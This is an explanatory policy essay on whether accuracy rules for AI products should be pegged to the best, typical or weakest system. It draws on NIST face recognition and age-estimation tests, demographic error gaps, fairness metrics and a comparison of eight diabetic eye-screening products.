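# Should AI rules be calibrated to the best systems or to the weakest deployed ones?

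## What does it mean to calibrate a rule to the best, the typical or the weakest system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) products that do the same job can have very different error rates. This gap is called the vendor spread. Anyone who writes a requirement, such as a legislator, a regulator or a hospital's purchasing office, therefore has to choose which system to base it on. They can use the best system, meaning the product with the best score on a stated measure at a stated date, or the typical system, meaning the median product. They can also use the weakest deployed system, meaning the worst performer in use, and set a level that even this product must reach.

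Age estimation software shows how much the best and weakest systems can differ. It guesses a person's age from a photograph, and shops and websites use the guess to decide whom to let in. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six developers' products. On one set of photographs, the best product wrongly passed 4.7 percent of people who were too young and the worst passed 35.3 percent, according to a trade press account, Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. A requirement to match the best product would have excluded nearly all the others, while a requirement that the worst could meet would have allowed software that passed about a third of minors. The range is wider still in face recognition, where Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, found miss rates from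 below 0.5 percent to above 10 percent across algorithms.

### Two errors and one threshold

A system that looks for something can fail in two ways. It can report a find where there is nothing to find (a false positive, or false alarm), or it can overlook something that is there (a false negative, or miss). The rates are:

- false positive rate = false alarms ÷ cases with nothing to find
- false negative rate = misses ÷ cases with something to find

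Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds, so it equals 1 minus the false negative rate. The false positive and false negative rates have different denominators. If a camera scans 10,000 passers-by and ten are on a watchlist, a false positive rate of 5 percent produces about 500 false alarms against at most ten true ones.

Both errors depend on a threshold. Face recognition software scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match when the score reaches the threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how testers measure the errors in database searches. They search with photographs of people who are not in the database and count the searches that return anyone at or above the threshold. Then they search with photographs of people who are in it and count the searches that fail to return the right person at or above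 the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the first count and raises the second. Age checks work the same way, with a "challenge age" as the threshold, and NIST's *daon 001*, a results page for one product, plots both errors against it. A shop that accepts anyone who looks 18 will serve many 16-year-olds, while one that requires customers to look 25 will serve few of them but turn away many adults.

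This trade-off is awkward for rule-writers because the developer does not settle it. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face tests, said in his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition* that the system owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. The same product can therefore have a false positive rate of 1 percent in one building and 6 percent in another. An owner can also meet a cap on false positives by raising the threshold and accepting more misses, without any improvement in the product. A rule cannot simply name a threshold either, because developers use different scales (some run from 0 to 1, others from 300 to 10,000) and often change them between versions. The usual remedy is to hold one error rate constant and compare the other. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, for instance, compares misses after setting each algorithm's threshold to give one false match per 100,000 comparisons overall.

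Some uses have no threshold. In a police investigation, the software often returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for an officer to look through. Grother and colleagues point out that the false positive rate is then 100 percent by construction, so a cap on it would ban the whole method without distinguishing better products from worse ones. The seriousness of a miss or a false positive also depends on the use. Grother told NIST that a miss when someone unlocks a phone means a second attempt, whereas a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

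Error rates can differ between groups of people as well as between products. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture, and at that threshold it may make more errors for one sex, age group, ethnicity or region of birth than for others. NIST calls this a demographic differential and avoids "bias" because that word has too many other meanings.

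A rule on differentials, the gaps in error rates between groups, must limit either the ratio or the difference between those rates, and the choice can reverse how systems rank. Suppose one product has false positive rates of 0.001 percent and 0.01 percent for two groups, and another has 1 percent for both. A limit on the ratio favours the second, although it is worse for both groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST has been concerned about this problem. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, which analyses 2023 test data, notes that the worst group's false positive rate is often more than 100 times the best group's, while the absolute gap is often under one percentage point. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally specified how large a differential is tolerable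 in any biometric application.

### Reference point, distance and updating

A performance requirement contains three decisions, and people often argue about one of them while meaning another.

One choice in calibrating a rule is the reference point, which can be the best, the typical or the weakest system. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 40 combinations of camera and matching software on 575 volunteers. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the top system identified 97.4 percent of people who walked through in pairs, the median 93 percent and the worst 64.4 percent. The organisers also set a fixed minimum, meaning a number that every product must reach however the others perform. They set it at 95 percent, which was stricter than the median, and 17 of the 40 combinations reached it.

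The second decision is how far a system may be from the reference point. "Match the best", "at most twice the best system's error" and "within two percentage points of the best" all use the same system as their reference point. If that system has an error of 1 percent, they permit errors of 1, 2 and 3 percent respectively.

The third is how often the figure changes. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in NIST's age-estimation test had fallen to 1.7 percent by a later round. A rule of "at most twice the best" would have allowed 9.4 percent in 2024 and 3.4 percent at that later round. The 1.7 percent figure also has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.0 percentage point, so sampling error could have put the limit anywhere between 1.4 and 5.4 percent.

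A relative requirement compares a product with other products, as in "at most twice the best" or "no worse than a product already on the market". Some laws refer to the "state of the art", which in legal use generally means accepted good practice, not the single best product. A relative requirement needs a current test in which an independent body runs the rival products on the same data under the same conditions. A fixed minimum requires testing only one product, but somebody has to choose the number and defend it. NIST's benchmarks provide both absolute and relative results, and Grother says explicitly that they are not certification.

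A regulator can also decline to set a numerical threshold. The UK's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites and some other services to use "highly effective" age checks. *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, from the communications regulator Ofcom, sets four criteria for these checks: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom decided against thresholds such as 99 percent accuracy "at this stage", according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. In Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement*, the trade association of the firms that sell age checks complains that without a clear minimum level of accuracy there will be legal disputes about what "highly effective" means. One of Ofcom's policy leads said that thresholds "may play a role" over time, in Biometric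 Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*.

The criteria leave companies, and then Ofcom's enforcement staff, to decide which system to use as the reference point and how far from it a service may be. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) tells services to vet their vendors regularly and holds them responsible even when they outsource the check. The question of updating the standard has also come up, because the government plans to bar under-16s from social media rather than because products have improved. Credit card checks can show that someone is an adult, but they do not work for 16- and 17-year-olds. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (October 2026) covers what the standard looks like at the new age.

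### Five products, worked through

Take five invented products that do the same job, all tested on the same data at the thresholds their owners use.

| Product | False positive rate | Share of use | Rate × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 0.10 |
| B | 2% | 15% | 0.30 |
| C | 3% | 20% | 0.60 |
| D | 6% | 40% | 2.40 |
| E | 15% | 15% | 2.25 |
| All | | 100% | 5.65 |

The best system has a false positive rate of 1 percent, and the median product, C, has 3 percent. The last column adds up to the use-weighted error, which is the average error rate with each product weighted by its share of actual use. It is 5.65 percent, nearly twice the median, because D, a mediocre product, has 40 percent of the market. This makes "typical" ambiguous. The median product has an error rate of 3 percent, but if all the checks were ranked by the accuracy of the product that ran them, the middle one would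 be D's, at 6 percent.

Suppose a rule excludes some products, and their users move to the remaining ones in proportion to those products' existing shares. A cap of 10 percent excludes only E. The other four contribute 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 2.40 = 3.40, and dividing by their combined share of 0.85 gives 4.0 percent. "Median or better" excludes D and E, which gives 1.00 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2 percent. The other rows are calculated the same way.

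| Rule | Products left | Use that has to move | Use-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0% | 5.65% |
| Cap at 10% | 4 | 15% | 4.0% |
| Median or better | 3 | 55% | 2.2% |
| At most twice the best | 2 | 75% | 1.6% |
| Match the best | 1 | 90% | 1.0% |

The cap, the first step down the table, prevents the most false alarms for each check it moves. Per 100,000 checks on people who should raise no alarm, it moves 15,000 checks to another product and prevents 1,650 false alarms, or 11 for every 100 checks moved. Tightening the rule to "median or better" moves another 40,000 checks and prevents about 1,780 more false alarms, between 4 and 5 per 100. The four suppliers left under the cap have to grow by 18 percent, whereas under the median rule A, B and C have to more than double their volume.

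The result depends a fair amount on where E's users are assumed to go. If they all switch to D, perhaps because it is the closest in price, the cap yields a use-weighted error of 4.3 percent instead of 4.0. If they all choose A, it yields 3.55. E's owners may instead raise their thresholds until the false positive rate falls to exactly 10 percent. Then nobody switches and the use-weighted error drops to 4.9, but E misses more of what it is supposed to find, which a rule on false positives alone would not measure.

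A relative rule can become stricter each time the regulator reapplies it. Suppose the regulator applies "median or better" again a year later, to the three survivors. Their median is 2 percent, so C is excluded, though it is as good as it was before. A third round excludes B. The regulator can prevent this by keeping the first median as the threshold, but that turns the relative requirement into a fixed one.

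Grother and colleagues refuse to average over algorithms because an application typically uses just one. They compare it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Weighting by use answers part of this objection, since it counts products people have and ignores entries that exist only in a test. But A's users still get 1 percent and E's get 15 percent, and nobody in the example experiences the average of 5.65 percent.

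### The case for each

People who want rules to follow the best system argue that the law should not tolerate avoidable errors. E wrongly flags 15 innocent people in every 100 and A flags one, so using A, which is already on sale, would have avoided at least 14 of E's 15 false alarms. Better accuracy also tends to help with fairness, since Grother and colleagues expect more accurate algorithms to have smaller demographic differentials. The weakest systems in a test are a poor guide to the market, according to the industry's trade body. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that many entries are at an early stage of development and that the weaker ones are less likely to end up in commercial products. A rule tied to the best system also tightens as the technology improves, without legislators having to amend it.

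The argument for calibrating a rule to the typical system is that the market can meet it. One developer's score, on one set of photographs on one date, is a weak basis for a legal duty, and if only one firm can meet the duty, that firm can charge what it likes. A median is a firmer basis because half the suppliers have already reached it independently. Buyers who must switch therefore have other products to choose from (three in the example, compared with one under "match the best"). The rule is also hard to call unreasonable, since each firm has to do only what its competitors are already doing. And because the median changes with practice, the regulator doesn't have to guess years in advance what score will be achievable.

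Defenders of a fixed minimum argue that a product's ranking doesn't help the person it affects, who usually did not choose it. Even the best product is too bad to use if every product on sale is bad, and the lowest-ranked may be good enough if all of them are good. Those who set a minimum must state openly how much error they will accept for a given use. Vendors can then design to that limit, and an auditor can check one product without testing its rivals, which is roughly what the age-check firms wanted from Ofcom. A minimum also concentrates disruption where it brings the most improvement. In the example, excluding E alone achieves more than a third of the improvement that the strictest rule could bring, and requires a sixth as many users to switch.

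## How far apart are face recognition systems, and is the most accurate one the fairest?

Differences between vendors are unusually easy to see in face recognition because NIST tests rival algorithms on the same photographs and publishes a score for each. The leading algorithms are now close in accuracy, followed by a long tail of weaker ones. Ranking the algorithms by fairness gives a different order. Some of the most accurate ones still produce false matches hundreds of times as often for one group of people as for another, while others have fairly even rates. Anyone who ties a rule to "the best system" has to decide whether that means the most accurate or the fairest.

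### How NIST runs the tests

Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs that no developer gets to see. A developer who had the photographs could tune the software to those faces, and the score would then be a poor guide to how it handles others. Entry is free, voluntary, and open to companies in any country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), not every company takes part.

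The tests cover two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. In identification, or one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a gallery, such as a police force's mugshots. The one-to-one test alone has received more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

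To compare groups, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about one comparison in 33,000 gives a false match overall. It then pairs different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and calculates a false match rate for each of 50 groups (two sexes, five age groups, five regions). These pairs are harder to tell apart than random pairs because people who share these traits tend to look more alike. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its travel and visa records don't contain.

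Setting the threshold this way gives every algorithm the same overall false match rate, so the more accurate algorithms are the ones that miss fewer true matches. An algorithm's accuracy ranking doesn't show how its false matches are divided among the 50 groups, so the one with the fewest misses can still do badly on fairness.

### The spread in accuracy

The Federation of American Scientists reports that in January 2025 the best one-to-one algorithm missed 0.13 percent of true matches on good frontal photographs. An algorithm from the company Iris ID, which Biometric Update places a little above the middle of the field, missed 1.08 percent even on the photographs where it ranked highest. That is about eight times as many, but the true gap is probably smaller, because Iris ID's figure comes from border photographs and a stricter threshold of one false match in a million, both of which raise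 the number of misses.

Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate fell by a factor of five for mugshot searches and by a factor of three for one-to-one matching. By 2025, the best method missed about one in 2,000 people when searching a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, with a false positive in about one search in 300. Errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years over several decades. If that trend holds, a developer that had the most accurate system and then didn't improve it for six years would make about eight times as many errors as the new leader.

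Grother illustrated this in his June 2026 talk with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms that Cogent (now part of Thales) and NEC supplied in 2014 failed to match them. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 and a Paravision one from 2025 both returned a strong match.

The photographs can affect accuracy as much as the choice of vendor. The best mugshot algorithm missed about one person in 30, instead of one in 500, when it matched a kiosk photograph against visa photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition can be expected to work: the head is turned or tipped by no more than about five degrees, and the light, focus and resolution are good. Inside it, he says, a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the right person is in the database and the stored picture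 is not too old. Liguori's (2026) conference summary of the talk, in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, similarly says that accuracy is near 100 percent, but only when all the conditions are right.

The accuracy gap between vendors is wider for teenagers, whose faces change quickly, than in the headline scores. Grother showed that a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces, missed 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys when the stored photograph was from their early teens and the search came ten years later. Some other algorithms did much better on the same task.

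### The 2019 study and the argument over it

Most of the public argument about fairness goes back to the 2019 study by Grother and colleagues. They tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

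False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. Miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On the application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false positive rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest, though several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. On US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had higher rates than men, and children and old people had higher rates than the middle-aged.

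Misses depended more on the photography. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up, and Black and white Americans had the lowest miss rates in those photographs. Border officers work in a hurry with worse light, and their photographs produced more misses for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A buyer can therefore reduce misses with better cameras, but these won't reduce the false positives that occur even with good portraits.

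However, some developers had supplied highly accurate search algorithms with "undetectable" false positive differentials. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and the Security Industry Association saw this as a rebuttal to the charge of bias. In their view, large differentials occur mainly in weaker algorithms, the best algorithms show that the technology itself is not biased, and buyers can avoid the problem by choosing well.

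People encounter whatever system their police force or shop has installed, not the best algorithm in NIST's test. Grother and colleagues described the submissions as prototypes that were "not necessarily available as mature integrable products". The industry association says weak entries seldom reach the market, but the same point applies to strong ones. Entry is voluntary, so some deployed products may never have been tested by NIST. A later test of software that British police were already using found large differences between ethnic groups. The "undetectable" result also covered only some search algorithms. Grother and colleagues found that differentials in one-to-one matching usually, but not always, carry over to search.

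I read the 2019 finding as proof that one algorithm can have both high accuracy and even error rates across demographic groups, so rule-writers can require both without demanding the impossible. But the finding doesn't guarantee that the most accurate algorithm will have even error rates.

### How fair are the leaders now?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, analyzed NIST's one-to-one results from March 2025. With the most accurate system, men from Eastern Europe in the 35-to-50 age group had a false positive rate of about one in 15,000. Among women from West Africa who were older than 65, the rate was about one in 50, which the Federation puts at 358 times as high. An owner who had set the threshold expecting one false match in 33,000 would have had more than 600 times that rate among the older women.

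Ratios are smaller for broader groups. Across all ages and both sexes, the most accurate algorithm's false positive rate for West Africans was 17.42 times its rate for Eastern Europeans. The average ratio among the ten best performers was about 23. Women had about 4.6 times the rate of men, and people over 65 had about 2.9 times the rate of people aged 20 to 35. So the most accurate algorithm was somewhat fairer than its closest rivals on region of birth, but its false positive rates still differed widely between groups.

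On one of his slides, Grother asked whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased. Below the question he showed an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Its false match rate was about one in 150 for the worst-off group on the chart and far below one in 10,000 for many others. Another slide showed an algorithm from Innovatrics, a company that Biometric Update lists among the most accurate. Its rate was one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, about 220 times the rate of one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

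There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- **Small groups are noisy.** NIST has fewer photographs of West African women over 65 than of West Africans in general, and dividing one noisy rate by another makes the noise worse. The figure of 358 also compares two groups out of 50 that lie far apart, and picking extremes tends to pick up chance as well. The ratios of 17 and 23 average over age and sex, so they are steadier.
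- **Labels can be wrong.** If the records hold one person's photographs under two names, a correct match counts as a false one. Such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records than in others.
- **Photographs differ by country.** Cameras and lighting vary, and some of the measured difference may come from them.
- **A vendor's scientist finds much less.** Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups.

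Klare's estimate comes from a conversation, with no published data behind it, and his company has an interest in the answer. It may also be an honest description of how one company's software performs on its own customers' photographs. The worries about labels and cameras are serious, but bad labels and cameras can't be the whole explanation, because every algorithm in a given test gets the same photographs with the same labels. In its one-to-many results, NIST reports one algorithm with a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another whose rate for every group is at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. Bad labels would have affected both algorithms, so most of a difference that large has to come from the software.

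Vendors can also change the gaps between demographic groups. The Federation's researchers started with the 12 companies behind the 20 most accurate systems. For the eight that had submitted at least four versions, they checked whether three ratios (West African to Eastern European, female to male, old to young) rose or fell over time. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced all three, SenseTime's had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. All eight became more accurate over the same period, so better accuracy alone does not seem to reduce the ratios.

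It is less clear how a vendor achieves more equal error rates. NIST attributes the disparities to training data that lacks variety and to developers not training the software to equalise false positive rates. Algorithms from East Asia tend to do better on East Asian faces, which fits that explanation. But the Federation also cites experiments in which balanced training data failed to produce equal performance, and a few in which less balanced data gave fairer results. A rule that prescribed balanced training data might therefore not make systems fairer, while a rule on measured error rates would leave the method to the vendor.

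### Ratios, gaps and the size of the database

Whether this matters depends partly on whether one compares two error rates by their difference (the absolute differential) or their ratio (the relative differential). In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, a system has an error rate of 2 percent for men and 4 percent for women, and a new version cuts these to 1 and 2 percent. The absolute differential halves, from two percentage points to one, but the relative differential is still 2.

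People who think the problem is largely solved tend to cite absolute error rates, which have fallen. They have a point. If a system errs once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, the ratio shouldn't matter. Today's rates may already be close to that for someone unlocking a phone.

Database searches are different, because each search is a large number of comparisons and each comparison is a chance to go wrong. As long as the rates are small, the approximation is:

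false positive rate of a search ≈ number of people in the gallery × false match rate of one comparison

In Grother's example, a casino compares each visitor with a list of 500 known cheats, using software that makes one false match in a million comparisons. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day cause about five false alarms.

NIST uses the same arithmetic to show what happens when the false match rate differs between groups. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software makes a false match once in 100,000 comparisons between two women, once in 10 million between two men, and never between a woman and a man. On single comparisons, the rates for women and men differ by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. But in a search of the whole gallery, the false positive rate is about 20 percent for women (20,000 ÷ 100,000)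 and 0.8 percent for men (80,000 ÷ 10 million). If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will be falsely matched, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

The make-up of the gallery also changes the result. NIST's test gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Having more East Asian women to match against accounts for a factor of about 3.4 in their 200-fold difference, which leaves a factor of about 60 for the software. In another NIST example, West African women have about 19 times the Eastern European women's rate, but because the gallery holds fewer West African women, the software's own differential is nearer 50. An operator whose gallery has a different mix will get different ratios from the same product, so a certificate based on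 NIST's gallery would not transfer.

This arithmetic does not fit every product. Some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or skip most of the comparisons, and some of these keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST advises testing search separately rather than inferring its performance from one-to-one scores.

The Federation gives another reason to keep watching the ratio. NIST measures differentials on good photographs, but police often use blurred stills from security cameras, where errors of every kind are far more common. A high ratio on good photographs may predict an equally high one on poor photographs, where the absolute differential would then be large too. NIST is more cautious, saying that poor photographs may widen or narrow the differentials, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers don't yet know which. I think the Federation's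 worry is reasonable, but for now it is a conjecture.

The use also determines whom a false positive harms. NIST compares a pharmacy that checks the identity of staff who dispense controlled drugs, an airline that boards passengers by face, and a stadium with a watchlist. At the pharmacy, a false positive lets someone pass as a colleague, which may harm the pharmacist whose name is on the record. At the boarding gate, it mostly harms the airline. At the stadium, almost nobody who walks past the camera is on the watchlist, so false positives harm bystanders, and a higher false positive rate for one group means that bystanders from that group get stopped more often.

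An owner can address this without changing vendors by setting the threshold according to the group with the highest false positive rate, as NIST recommends. Raising the threshold causes more misses for everybody. Accuracy does help fairness here, because an algorithm that starts with very few misses usually leaves more room to raise the threshold. A buyer who chose the top performer of March 2025 and left the threshold at its usual setting would get none of that benefit.

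### Scoring fairness with one number

To compare algorithms, NIST summarizes the rates for all the groups in a few measures. The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest group rate by the lowest. The worst-to-mean ratio divides the highest by the average, and NIST calculates it with both the ordinary average and the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the product of their rates. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average gap between two groups divided by twice the average rate. It runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors.

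These measures can disagree. Take two invented products, X and Y, and four groups of people, with false matches counted per 100,000 comparisons.

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| False matches in the four groups | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 1, 10, 10, 11 |
| Average | 3 | 8 |
| Worst minus best | 8 | 10 |
| Worst ÷ best | 9 | 11 |
| Worst ÷ average | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 5.2 | 1.9 |
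| Gini coefficient | 0.67 | 0.31 |

For X, three of the six pairs of groups differ by 8 and the other three by 0, so the average gap is 4. The Gini coefficient is this gap divided by twice the average rate, or 4/6 = 0.67.

X has the better worst-to-best ratio, while Y scores better on the other three ratio-type measures. But X performs at least as well as Y for every group, and ten times better for two of them. Y looks fairer because it performs about equally badly for three groups. The vendor could improve X's Gini coefficient by making the product worse for the people it now serves well.

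This problem affects anyone writing a fairness requirement, including the drafters of laws such as Virginia's, which asks for minimal variation between groups. The international standard for these tests requires two of the measures, the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. A limit on the worst-off group's rate, used with whichever ratio the drafters prefer, would at least rule out the result in the table.

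### The rankings in late 2026

The leading face recognition systems are getting closer in accuracy. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between search algorithms were narrowing in August 2026, and that vendors were competing on scale, faces in profile and real-world performance. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the top one-to-one algorithms were also converging, with competition shifting towards demographics and difficult photographs.

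The rankings still change quickly at the top. In mid-September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the search rankings soon after an impressive first appearance in the one-to-one test (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*). Within a week one-to-one matching had new leaders too, but the differences between demographic groups persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). The top few systems are now close enough that a buyer gives up little accuracy by choosing among them on fairness.

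Idemia's record suggests that an algorithm can be both highly accurate and fair, though the evidence is the company's own account of its NIST scores. In 2022 it announced that one of its algorithms had the most even false match rates among the 100 most accurate. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, that algorithm ranked between fourth and ninth on accuracy, depending on the photographs, so the fairest of the group was not the most accurate. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said that it ranked first in most of NIST's search scenarios, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and was in the "top tier" for fairness on false positives. This is a weaker fairness claim than the one from 2022, because several companies can share a top tier.

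Since October 2026, NIST has required developers new to its search test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The rule should keep some of the weakest newcomers out of the search tables. The published spread may then shrink even if the products that police forces and shops already use stay the same.

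## How far apart are medical AI products?

Hospitals have less evidence for comparing products than buyers of face recognition do, because researchers seldom test rival medical products on the same patients. Diabetic eye screening is one of the better-studied exceptions. Nearly all the products tested there detect advanced disease, but one flags 14 times as many healthy people as another. On chest X-rays, products can differ widely even in how well they detect disease.

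### Eight products on the same eyes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age, but early treatment can prevent or delay the loss of sight. The English National Health Service (NHS) therefore photographs the eyes of people with diabetes every year or two. Up to three trained graders examine each person's photographs, more than 12 million images a year in total. Software could check the photographs first, so that graders examine only those from visits where it reports disease or can't read the images.

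*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial triage products on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. All eight had European certification as medical devices or were waiting for it. No company had trained its software on these images, and none saw the human grades. The researchers ran all eight products on one server and compared each result with the final human grade for the worse eye.

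The grades run from no visible disease, through mild-to-moderate and moderate-to-severe disease, to proliferative disease, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and can bleed. Graders also look for maculopathy, damage to the central part of the retina that people use for reading. Patients with either of the two most severe grades, or with maculopathy at any grade, have "referable" disease and may need hospital treatment. Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 24,479 showed referable disease.

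The table gives the percentage of visits that each product flagged at each human-assigned grade. The last column gives the share of all visits that would still need a human grader.

| Product | No visible disease | Mild-to-moderate with maculopathy | Moderate-to-severe | Proliferative | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 4.3 | 79.9 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Remidio | 8.6 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 28.3 |
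| OphtAI | 13.2 | 87.3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 34.1 |
| Retmarker | 18.2 | 79.5 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 32.7 |
| EyeArt | 26.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 48.5 |
| DRISTi | 38.9 | 83.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 49.8 |
| Eyecheckup | 50.6 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 64.9 |
| NEC | 61.4 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 73.5 |

The vendors differ little on the two most severe grades. The first human grader saw some disease in 98.4 percent of the proliferative cases, so the software roughly matches people there. The gap between vendors widens to 19 percentage points for mild-to-moderate disease with maculopathy, where sensitivity runs from 79.5 to 98.3 percent, and to 57 points for false positives. Some of the gap on milder disease may come from the human grades, because graders often disagree about mild cases and most visits that the first grader marks as healthy are never checked again.

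### Missed disease against extra work

Of every 1,000 people with no visible disease, MONA sends 43 to a human grader and NEC sends 614. Both products find at least 96 percent of serious disease. On this evidence, a programme short of graders would choose MONA, which removes 77 percent of visits from the graders' queue, compared with 26 percent for NEC.

The argument for NEC is that it finds disease that MONA misses. If the table's rates held for all the London visits, NEC would send about 102,000 more visits to graders than MONA and find about 3,500 more cases of referable disease, or roughly one extra case for every 29 extra visits. Nearly all the extra cases are mild-to-moderate disease with maculopathy. In the two most severe grades combined, MONA misses about 125 cases and NEC about 18.

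Moving from MONA to Remidio, from Remidio to OphtAI, or from OphtAI to EyeArt adds between 14 and 17 visits for each extra case detected, while moving from EyeArt to NEC adds about 400. So a buyer who cares a good deal about missed disease has a strong reason to prefer EyeArt to MONA, but would need to put an extremely high value on each case to choose NEC, even though NEC has the highest sensitivity of the eight products.

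Which system is best therefore depends on how many wasted readings are acceptable to avoid one missed case, so a rule has to set that number to identify the best system. Suppose a regulator required products to find 95 percent of referable disease and flag no more than 20 percent of people without visible disease. EyeArt, Eyecheckup and NEC would meet the first condition, and MONA, Remidio, OphtAI and Retmarker would meet the second, but no product would meet both.

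Some differences between the products involve no trade-off. EyeArt finds more referable disease than Eyecheckup and raises fewer false alarms, and OphtAI beats DRISTi in the same way. MONA also beats Retmarker, but only by half a point on referable disease, and Retmarker does slightly better on proliferative cases. A rule-writer could reject Eyecheckup and DRISTi at these settings without deciding how to weigh missed disease against the workload from false alarms.

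Six of the eight products also came with a second certified threshold, designed to catch only more severe disease. At that threshold they raised fewer false alarms and found less referable disease, though some still found nearly all the severe cases. Part of the spread in the table therefore reflects where each company set its threshold, as in face recognition.

The procedure around the software also changes the result. Rudnicka and colleagues tried sending a grader everyone whose eyesight was 6/12 or worse, where 6/12 means reading at six metres what a person with normal sight reads at twelve. Sensitivity for referable disease rose from 84–99 percent to 87–99 percent across the products, so this simple step helped the weakest ones most. It also raised the smallest share of visits sent to graders from 23 to 35 percent, which removes a large part of MONA's advantage. Most of the referable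 disease that the software missed in people with good eyesight was not urgent. Among 18,887 cases of referable disease in this group, the products missed between 5 and 24 that needed urgent referral.

### Differences between groups of patients

Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the products perform equitably, and the figures for severe disease support this. Within a single product, sensitivity for the two most severe grades typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or local deprivation, and by up to seven points for the oldest patients. For mild-to-moderate disease with maculopathy, it usually varied by less than five points, but by up to 16 between age groups.

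False positive rates varied far more, with gaps of 0.5 to 44 percentage points within a single product. The direction of the racial gap also differed between products. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 54 percent of white patients and 38 percent of Black patients, while EyeArt flagged 36 percent of white patients and 48 percent of Black patients. DRISTi also flagged 25 percent of people aged 30 to 44 and 66 percent of those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils, which spoil photographs of older people's eyes, may explain some of the age gap, and they also hinder human graders.

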